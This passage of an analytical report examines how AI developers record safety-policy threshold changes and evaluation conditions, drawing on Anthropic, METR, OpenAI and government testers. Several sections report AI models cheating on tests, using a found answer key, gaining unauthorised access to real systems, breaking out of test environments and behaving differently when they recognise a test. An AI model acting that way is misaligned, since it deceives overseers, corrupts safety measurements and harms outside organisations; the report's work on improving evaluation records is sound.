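| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 24 February | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | A model significantly helps threat actors to make weapons far worse than COVID-19 |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Models could replace all research staff, or AI doubles the rate of progress compared with a world without its help | No change |
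| 3.2 | 29 April | No change | No change |
| 3.3 | 26 May | No change | A model can substitute for scarce specialists in making weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| 3.4 | 8 July | The rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped much | No change |

(Version 3.2 dealt with outside review. It let the Trust request reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.)

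The February wording on research in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* could refer to AI doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. After readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic specified in April that it meant the rate at which models improve.

The two readings differ widely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, a factor of 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, estimates how large a boost to research labour this would take. Her simple model treats labour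 and computing power for experiments as equally important, so the boost to labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or ninefold for a threefold speed-up. Because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, she puts the likely figure at around ten, though she is very uncertain. A company whose researchers had become three times as productive would therefore have crossed the threshold on one reading but be far short of it on the other.

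On its website, Anthropic called the April update minor and denied that it significantly changed the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, the company described the changes as "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that the one to the research threshold "involves some substantive changes". Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added a test of whether models could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. It also made the doubling count if the company either observes or expects it, wording that became important in November.

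An invented example shows the effect of the July change. Suppose models improved by 10 points a year before AI helped much, would now improve by only 6 without its help, and actually improve by 12. The company has crossed the threshold under the April wording, because 12 is twice 6, but the July wording would require an improvement of 20, twice the original rate. Anthropic argues that AI is only offsetting a slowdown in such a case, so the trend might continue at the same pace. The threshold is meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development more and more. Version 3.4 also requires that further acceleration "seems likely", while version 3.1 required only that it could happen.

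That argument would make sense whatever the company's current rate of progress, which is a point in its favour. But both edits make the threshold harder to cross, and they took effect a week before 15 July. The next Risk Report covered Anthropic's models up to that date and placed the company just under the threshold. The changelog entry doesn't include the estimate at the time or the verdict under the previous wording, so readers can't tell from it whether the edits affected the outcome.

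The weapons threshold now requires more help from the model but less severe harm. In February, a model would cross it by significantly helping, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Since May, the model has to let a well-funded team do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Weapons comparable to COVID-19 now count, whereas earlier they had to be far worse. Anthropic explains the change in a single line, saying that the new text better tracks "the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz finds replacing experts reasonable as the main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

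The wording matters for the September verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reached under the new text. The biologists' median rating of 2 out of 4 is weak evidence that the model could replace a leading specialist, but it is harder to rule out confidently that the model would count as "significantly" helping an expert-backed team.

Anthropic published redlines, which mark every addition and deletion, for versions 3.1 to 3.3 of its policy. It lists none for version 3.0, the biggest change, though a redline of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable. The company did publish an explanation (Anthropic, 2026), and outsiders compared the versions, for instance in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to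 do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its main argument for the change is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace of AI development.

The rewrite also removed "AI R&D-4", the threshold at which a model can fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. From outside, Anthropic could appear to have removed the threshold just as its models were reaching it. In Anthropic's defence, the main duty attached to the threshold was to write a case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing aims of its own. The company had already promised to write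 such reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and version 3.0 has a separate threshold for sabotage.

Of the six items listed at the start of this section, Anthropic's record covers wording and dates well but reasons unevenly. The policy sets out who approves changes in general, but the entries don't name who approved each one. They also don't list the models judged under each version, so a reviewer would have to work that out by matching dates.

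### When a test can no longer rule anything out

Anthropic's difficulty with Opus 4.6 came partly from saturated tests. A test meant to rule out a capability stops being useful well before it saturates. In the example with a 60% cut-off, a score below 60% was good evidence that the model could not give PhD-level advice. Once a model scores 65%, the test can no longer rule out that capability in the model, or probably in any stronger successor, even though scores could still rise by 35 points.

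From then on, the accurate entry is "not ruled out", and the company needs other evidence. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of the autonomy tests had saturated by February 2026. Anthropic's judgement that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

METR reviewed that judgement in May and did not think the report adequately supported it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when each person is about 6% of the sample. METR would probably have rejected the judgement on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the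 absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

Anthropic's conclusion in February was probably right, but its evidence did not establish it. A record that included only verdicts would show this as a success. METR documented its own review carefully, publishing one review of the report as it first received it and another of the version it expected after corrections. It asked readers to rely on the first.

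When a test can no longer rule out a capability, the record should include the date, the model that passed the cut-off, and whatever evidence replaced the test. If a new test replaces the old one, the company should run both on a few of the same models. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a more capable model or an easier test. The replacement also needs a cut-off set in advance, so that the company doesn't decide what the results mean after seeing them. For a survey, the cut-off could be "if three of 16 researchers say yes, we treat the capability as present".

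The record should also state what the company will do while it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. For example, Anthropic promised to write sabotage reports regardless of the threshold, which removed much of the incentive to reach a convenient conclusion. Carrying on as if the model had passed the test is easier, but hard to justify when the company has just lost its evidence for that.

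Developers have a reasonable argument against fixing particular tests in a policy. Anthropic stopped doing so in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and because predefined tests might miss new risks. It now requires an argument based on all the evidence. This approach is more flexible, but outsiders can no longer look up in advance which result would count against the company, so the record of changes becomes more important.

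By August 2026, Anthropic was relying more on trends. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company again rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. One of its remaining measures was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The slope of such a trend depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The list of included models belongs in the record because this choice moved the estimate close to the threshold of 2.

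### A speed-up of just under two

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report on 14 August. In the public version, the company said AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The research threshold had therefore not been crossed.

The private version was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

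In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then.

Anthropic could reply that its public sentence was accurate, since its best estimate was below 2, it expected any error to be in the reassuring direction, and the outside reviewers agreed with it about the risk. But the estimate was far too uncertain for the gap between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study whose evidence Anthropic largely redacted, also estimated a speed-up of about 2. According to Mowshowitz, its range ran from about 1.3 to 3. A score of 57% against a cut-off of 60% presents the same problem. The policy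 requires "double the rate of progress" without specifying whether the central estimate has to reach 2 or only the top of the range. Anthropic was therefore free to use the central estimate, but it could have told readers how close that estimate was to 2.

The verdict also affected whether the policy required an outside review. A model that crosses the research threshold counts as "highly capable", and if a Risk Report covering such a model is significantly redacted, Anthropic must have at least one outside organisation review it. Below the threshold, a review is optional unless the Trust asks for one. METR reviewed the August report anyway, with extensive access to internal data, but in another year the company might not have invited outside reviewers.

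The record of a close call should contain more than the words "not crossed". A reviewer would want to see the central estimate and its range, the reasons for thinking the error lay in one direction, and any evidence that pointed the other way. She would also want to know who made the final judgement, whether anyone disagreed, what would have happened if the verdict had gone the other way, and when the company planned to look again. Most of this fits in a paragraph. If some of it has to stay confidential, the public statement should still seem fair to someone who has read the private version.

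An outsider can check that without seeing any raw data. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR, using only that report's internal text. The same access would have been enough to catch the gap in the research section, because the private report contained both the sentence about exceeding 2 and the figures behind 1.97. Version 3.4 of the policy requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made a redaction, but readers still can't tell whether the missing passage weakens the sentence next to it.

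Anthropic's verdict changed within days of METR's review. In a securities filing at the start of November, which Cotra quotes, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 6 November Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, concluded from METR's assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

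Under the wording in force since April, an expected doubling is enough, so Anthropic applied its rule as written. Whether the doubling had already happened still matters for the record, because the August verdict may have been wrong if it had, but could stand if Anthropic only came to expect the doubling in the autumn. The policy sets no time limit on "expect", so a company that thinks progress will double three years from now could arguably have met the threshold today. To determine when Anthropic met the threshold, a reviewer would need dated forecasts from inside the company, including those from July and August.

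### A threshold that everyone agrees a model has crossed

OpenAI's rating of its latest models' cyberattack capability is a simpler case. The company rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

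On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The institute had hardened this one and had not deliberately planted a way in. It reported that both models took over the network without help in every completed run and did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

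The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating. A "yes" like this is much easier to confirm than Anthropic's "not yet", and OpenAI had little to gain by exaggerating the danger of its own products. The outside test matters mainly because readers no longer have to rely on the company's own account of what its models can do.

The institute also recorded the conditions that made the attack easier. It had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The error is the hardest to account for, because nobody knows how much it helped without a repeat run. Since the institute disclosed it, readers can treat the result as strong evidence about attacks that start with some access and weaker evidence about attacks from outside. They can also see that the institute's hardest range can measure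 little further improvement. If the next model also succeeds every time, the result won't show whether it is better at attacking networks than GPT-6.2 Astra.

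## Recording how the test was run

The UK AI Security Institute's note about its setup error changed what readers could conclude from the cyber test. Other test conditions can matter as much, so evaluators need to record them even when nothing goes wrong.

Three documents set out what to record. STREAM, the 2025 reporting standard, is the most detailed. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), is written for outside evaluators who run automated tests. *Best Practice* builds on the initial public draft of AI 800-2, guidance on automated benchmark evaluations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), is shorter and applies to evaluations of all kinds.

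| Field | STREAM | International Network | ISED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Versions tested, and whether any matches the released one | Version, provider and known serving details | Version |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and attempts to get around them | On or off, and why | Not named |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, sampling, resource limits | The same, plus settings tried and discarded | Prompts and settings |
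| Test items | Number, and how any subset was chosen | Split between tuning and final test | Content, language, date, public or private |
| Answer format | Format, and departures from the designer's method | Format | Kinds of question and answer |
| Grading | Who or what graded, how, and with what agreement | Grader's logs, and a check against human grades | Grader's version and prompt, and extent of human checks |
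| Human baseline | Who took part, how, and how their test differed | Sound baselines where useful | Not named |
| Runs | Number of runs, with uncertainty | Number of trials, and purpose of each run | Confidence intervals |
| Environment | Outline, for agent tests | Logs of the model's interactions with it | Not named |
| Test recognition | No criterion | Any recognition the model voices, and its possible effect | Not named |

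The right choice for several of these fields depends on the purpose of the test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide to designing, running and reporting tests, defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than specific capabilities. A company that wants to know how a product treats its users should test it as users get it. If the company wants to know how much an attacker could get from the model, it should switch off the safeguards and put serious effort into the prompts. A model could do well on the first test and produce alarming results on the second, so the record should start with the question the test was meant to answer.

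### Model version and safeguards

The reviewer will want to know whether the company released the same model it tested. McCaslin and colleagues warn that snapshots from earlier in training are often less capable than the final model. Their sample entry identifies each version by name and time stamp. If a company tested only earlier versions, its report must estimate how their capabilities differ from the released model's to get full credit under STREAM. A brief description in words is enough, because there is no established method for making this estimate.

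A product name may not identify which safeguards were in place during a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos allows for vetted customers. A biology score recorded for "Claude 5.1" would be of little use unless the record also gave the level of safeguards.

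When evaluators reach a model over the internet, the provider may update it without changing its name. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to record the endpoint (the address that receives the requests), the version and the date of access. The International Network also asks for the provider's name, because two companies may serve the same model differently. One might accept only shorter inputs, or use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The network recommends a small trial run to check that results roughly match published scores, so that evaluators don't mistake a badly served model for an incapable one.

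Safeguards can lower a score in a similar way. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and correctly answers 50 of the other 70. Its score is 50%, below a cut-off of 60%, but it got 71% of the questions it attempted right. An attacker who knows a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) might see performance closer to 71%. STREAM asks developers to disclose how much refusals affected the test and how hard the evaluators tried to get around them.

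Turning safeguards off doesn't guarantee the highest score, though. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. They suggest that the extra training that stops a model from refusing may also make it less capable. They recommend testing both versions, and the record then needs to show which version produced each score.

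### Elicitation

Elicitation covers the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of how much it can matter:

| Set-up | Sampling | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Average of five runs | 47.3% |
| More scaffolding | Average of five runs | 52.6% |
| More scaffolding and higher resource limits | Best of five | 63.7% |

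Scaffolding is the software around a model that manages its steps and tools. With a cut-off of 60%, the company would clear the model under the first two set-ups but not the third. The third changes both the resource limits and the sampling, so a reader can't tell which of them raised the score.

With "best of five" scoring, a model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of giving at least one correct answer in five independent attempts. Evaluators can always identify a correct answer because they have the answer key, but an attacker benefits from the extra attempts only if he can recognise the right answer among the five. The record should therefore include the number of attempts and how the evaluators chose the one that counted.

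AI agents use tools and work through many steps. Anthropic writes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its scaffold (which Anthropic calls a harness) working together. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A list of prompts and settings might have been enough to repeat those evaluations, but repeating an agent test also requires the scaffold's code, the tools and the limits on time and computing.

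STREAM gives full credit only for a fairly detailed account that covers how the prompts were designed (with examples where possible), the resource limits and the sampling settings. A phrase such as "custom fine-tuning" earns little credit unless the report describes the data. One sampling setting, temperature, controls how random the model's choice of words is. The International Network notes that even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary for technical reasons, such as the way a provider groups requests, so a reviewer who repeats a test and gets a slightly different score hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

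Evaluators usually try several prompts before settling on one. If they try 20 on the same questions and report the best score, part of that score is luck. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final test. The record should show which questions went into which set and why.

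The split leaves fewer questions for the final test, which makes the score less certain. If the invented company kept 50 of its 200 questions for that test, a score of 57% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 71%, compared with 50% to 64% on all 200. The network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb. I expect many companies testing for a dangerous capability would prefer a slightly inflated score on 200 questions to a fair but very uncertain one on 50.

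### Test items

STREAM asks for the number of questions and, if the evaluators used only part of a longer test, how they chose that part. If the company runs only the 50 hardest of its 200 questions, the score will fall, and a cut-off set for the full test will become easier to stay under. A subset can also improve a test. Dropping the less relevant 30% of questions in the STREAM example would tie the score more closely to the threat. In both cases, the old cut-off needs adjusting.

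ISED also asks when the evaluators or their suppliers wrote the questions, in which languages, and whether the questions are public. Some answers change over time, so an old answer key could mark a correct answer wrong, as with ISED's example, "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorized answers. ISED proposes keeping some questions private so that evaluators can compare scores on the private and public questions.

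### Answer format and the Virology Capabilities Test

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos, and then to choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the first question will get the second right by elimination, so the two questions provide different kinds of evidence about a person's knowledge of geography.

The same problem arose with the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI used an early version for its April 2025 report on o3, in a format where the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better at this work.

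SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, where the model has to identify every correct option. Both scored lower, but o3, the newer model, now led o1 by 44% to 35%, or about a quarter more correct answers. The choice of format could therefore determine whether a company that compares each release with the last one sees any increase in risk.

The recommended format is harder partly because guesses are less likely to be right. With five options, a random guess finds a single correct answer 20% of the time. If any combination of one or more options could be correct, there are 31 possibilities, and a random guess finds the right one about 3% of the time. Partial knowledge also helps less, because ruling out two options still leaves seven possible combinations.

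*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the single-answer test may have saturated at 59%. That is plausible but not certain, because the early version had a slightly different set of questions and SecureBio, not OpenAI, ran the later test. Isolating the effect of the format would require running the same questions in both formats with the same prompts and tools.

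OpenAI stated in its report that it had used the single-answer format. It could not have flagged this as a departure from SecureBio's recommendation, which SecureBio published only afterwards, but it could have explained how the format might affect the comparison. OpenAI did explain its changes to another test, ProtocolQA, which it had converted from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

### Grading

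A simple program can grade multiple-choice answers. Longer answers need people or another AI model, and then the grader becomes part of the measurement.

For human graders, STREAM calls for reporting their number, qualifications and instructions, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how the evaluators settled disagreements. In one of its invented examples, three experts grade each answer, discuss any differences, and exclude the 7% of answers on which they can't agree. Exclusions like these can move a score across a nearby threshold. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, the graders exclude 14, and they mark 100 of the other 186 correct. The score is about 54%, but it would be 50% if all 14 were counted as wrong and 57% if all 14 were counted as right.

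The record should also show how far the graders agreed beyond what chance would produce. If two graders each mark a random 90% of answers correct, they will agree on 82% of them. A common measure that corrects for chance agreement is Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two graders each mark 90% of answers correct and agree on 91% of them, kappa is only 0.5.

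For automated graders, all three documents call for reporting how well the grader matches human judgement. It also matters to record which model did the grading, since McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that grading models give higher marks to answers from their own model family. In their sample entry, three experts regrade 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the automated ones. A rank correlation shows whether the two sets of grades put the answers in a similar order, but it would not reveal that a grader took one mark off every answer, so the average difference between human and automated grades is also worth recording.

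Cheating needs a grading rule of its own. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
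| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks measure reliably |

All three estimates come from the same runs. A record of only the first would make it seem that METR knew far more about the model than it did. METR also notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to record them.

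### Human baselines

Comparing a model with people is only fair if both took much the same test. Under STREAM, evaluators should report how they recruited the participants and got them to perform well, and how the human test differed from the model's. For example, if experts answered only questions in their own specialties while the model answered everything, the comparison makes the model look weaker than it is.

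Differences in format can also favour the model. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added expert scores from other publications, and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Expert scores are a much more informative comparison than an older Gemini's. But on the virology test, as the paper discloses, the experts had to find every correct option while the model had to find only one, so the comparison favours the model by an unknown amount.

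### Runs

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, so evaluators should report the number of runs beside the score. They should also link each published score to the runs that produced it. The International Network recommends labelling runs by purpose, such as debugging, development or final test, and recording the exact version of the evaluation code.

Fortune (2026) reported a case where such links would have helped readers. It compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of its Astra model and found that several scores had changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. The score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an internal version of the cybersecurity test ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the earlier score. Readers couldn't tell from the page alone which run each number came from. Corrections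 are normal, and a higher number may come from a legitimate run under different settings.

### Test environment and network access

An agent test runs on particular machines, with particular files, accounts and network connections. If the agent can reach the internet, it may be able to look up the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount an incident that Anthropic published in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. The score therefore no longer measured only skill at web research.

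Network access can also put other people's systems at risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two sets of incidents from cybersecurity tests. In the first, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations after a misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment let them reach the internet. In the second, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. In both cases, the evaluators had intentionally switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

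The record should therefore state the access the model actually had as well as the access the evaluators intended. In the first case, a record based on the plan would have wrongly stated that the model had "no internet access". Automatically trying to reach an outside address at the start of each run, and logging the result, might have exposed the fault.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company began a large review of old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic could find the three incidents only because it had kept the transcripts, since a summary of the scores and planned set-up would not have shown them.

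### Whether the model recognised the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this difference the Evaluation Differential, *P*_T − *P*_D, where *P*_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and *P*_D is its rate in conditions like real use.

They prove that an average score can't reveal this difference. Suppose one model follows a safety rule every time in test-like conditions and never in ordinary ones, while another follows it half the time in both. Both average 50% over an equal mix of conditions, but the Evaluation Differential is 100 percentage points for the first and zero for the second. Averaging more runs of the same mix won't distinguish them, so the record needs results for each condition.

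Models seem to recognise many tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Recognition doesn't prove that the model behaved differently, but an experiment by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research provides stronger evidence that it can affect behaviour. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning.

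The record should state whether evaluators measured a model's recognition of tests from what it wrote or from its internal activity. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the lower rate is "not an unambiguous improvement on its own". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a similar caution in OpenAI's system card. The newer model might notice tests less often, or notice them just as often and mention it less.

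A narrow search can also miss relevant reasoning. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the scenario given to the model. A model can reason this way without deciding whether it is being tested or trained. For example, a search for phrases such as "this is a test" won't find reasoning about how a grader will mark the answer.

Evaluators should then record how recognising the test affected the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for test awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company for measuring this but objects that the company says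 little about whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

A first step would be to report results separately for transcripts where the model recognises the test and transcripts where it does not. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of the first group and 6% of the second. If it recognises the test 43% of the time, the overall rate is about 4.3%, but its rate in real use may be closer to 6%. The comparison is imperfect because the scenarios that look most like tests may differ in other ways too. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose repeating the same tasks in realistic conditions and removing possible cues one at a time. This takes more work, and some tasks have no realistic equivalent. For those tasks, they say the record should describe the effect of recognising the test as undetermined.

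The exact wording of the task also matters. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, writes that telling a model what a safety test is checking can move its score by 74 points. His example is an OpenAI experiment in which changing the stated objective affected the results of GPT-6.1 Sol. Recognizing the test may not explain the whole change, since a clearer objective also tells the model what to do. Keeping the full wording on file at least lets a reviewer see which instructions produced the score.

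### When the model is no longer available

The company may have retired the hosted model by the time the reviewer starts work, so how much she can check depends mostly on the logs. The International Network recommends keeping the inputs, the outputs, the model's interactions with its environment and the automated grader's logs. It warns that these records may be impossible to interpret later without the model version, provider, code version and settings.

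With these records, a reviewer can have experts regrade the old answers, recalculate the score under another rule, and search the transcripts for refusals, cheating or signs that the model recognized it was being tested. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a reviewer can learn from one set of runs. She can also give the same questions to new human participants, or to a current model to see whether the test still works.

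She can't try a better prompt, allow more attempts or remove the cues that showed the model it was being tested. Testing the model's successor wouldn't solve this, because Vishwarupe and colleagues say the results of such repeat tests apply only to the version tested. If the company kept the model's weights (the numbers that define it), it could run the model again for her. It would also need the old scaffold, tools and safeguards, and the results might differ if its serving software had changed.

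In the virology case, even a complete log would not have been enough. A record of the one answer a model chose doesn't show which answers it would have chosen if asked to select every correct one, so SecureBio had to run o1 and o3 again. If both models had no longer been available, the tie at 59% would have remained the only direct comparison between them on that test.

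## Recording results so they can be compared, and how complete public records are

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, had published scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The scores differed because different software put the questions to the model and marked its answers. Both were genuine, but nobody could compare them properly without knowing which program had produced each.

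### What to record besides the score

The most useful thing to add is the outcome on each question. When the invented company found eleven faulty questions, the reviewer could recalculate the score because the run log showed which questions the model had answered correctly.

Item-level outcomes also make it easier to compare models. Suppose the company's next model gets 60 of the same 100 questions right, six more than the old one. Calculated from the totals alone, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. But the item-level outcomes might show that the new model got six questions right that the old one got wrong, and did no worse on any other question. If the two models were equally able, each question on which they differed would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of all six favoring the same model would be 2 ×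 0.5⁶, or about 3%. If the new model had instead done better on 23 questions and worse on 17, the totals would be the same, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 43% of the time.

Error bars need labels because they can represent different measures of uncertainty. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used 95% confidence intervals in one chart and standard errors in another when it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI labelled both, but if someone copied the numbers into one table without the labels, the results with standard errors would look about twice as precise as they would with 95% confidence intervals.

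Technical failures can also change the verdict. Suppose the model answered 54 questions correctly and 36 wrongly, and a tool crashed on the remaining ten. The score is 54% if the company counts the crashes as wrong answers, but 60% if it leaves them out, which is no longer below the cut-off. The record should therefore list each failure with its cause, along with any whole runs that the team discarded. It should also point to the run log and name whoever ran the test, because a developer has an interest in the result that an outside tester usually lacks.

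Scores for older models need the same details. OpenAI's 2026 system card *GPT-5.5 Instant* compares the new model with the latest versions of earlier models, and says the earlier models' scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. This comparison is reasonable, but it gives an earlier model two correct scores, which readers can tell apart only by date and version.

### A common format

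Every Eval Ever is a file format for results and a public database of them. Researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere developed it after consulting well over a hundred colleagues. By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for some 22,000 models, translated from 31 other formats. Each record has up to five blocks:

| Block | What it records |
| --- | --- |
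| Source | Who produced the result, their relationship to the developer, and whether it came from a test run or a published page |
| Model | Name, developer, and the hosting service or local software that ran the model |
| Settings | Temperature, output limit, prompt template, tools and similar choices |
| Results | For each metric, the score, its range, whether higher is better, and any uncertainty |
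| Individual questions (optional) | Prompt, reference answer, model's answer, score and any error |

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts four blocks and treats the last as an extra. If a contributor supplies the last block, the main record gives its file's location, number of rows and checksum. A checksum is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it normally changes if someone alters them.

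*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes a real record of a test by the software company Writer. Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The record lists Writer as a third party and includes the version of its test software and the time of the run. It also gives the model's accuracy as 0.843, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

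The record doesn't include an uncertainty estimate or the number of questions. The accompanying benchmark description covers all 448 GPQA questions, but the Diamond subset has 198. A reader who assumed 448 would calculate a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points, when the correct figure is about ±5.1.

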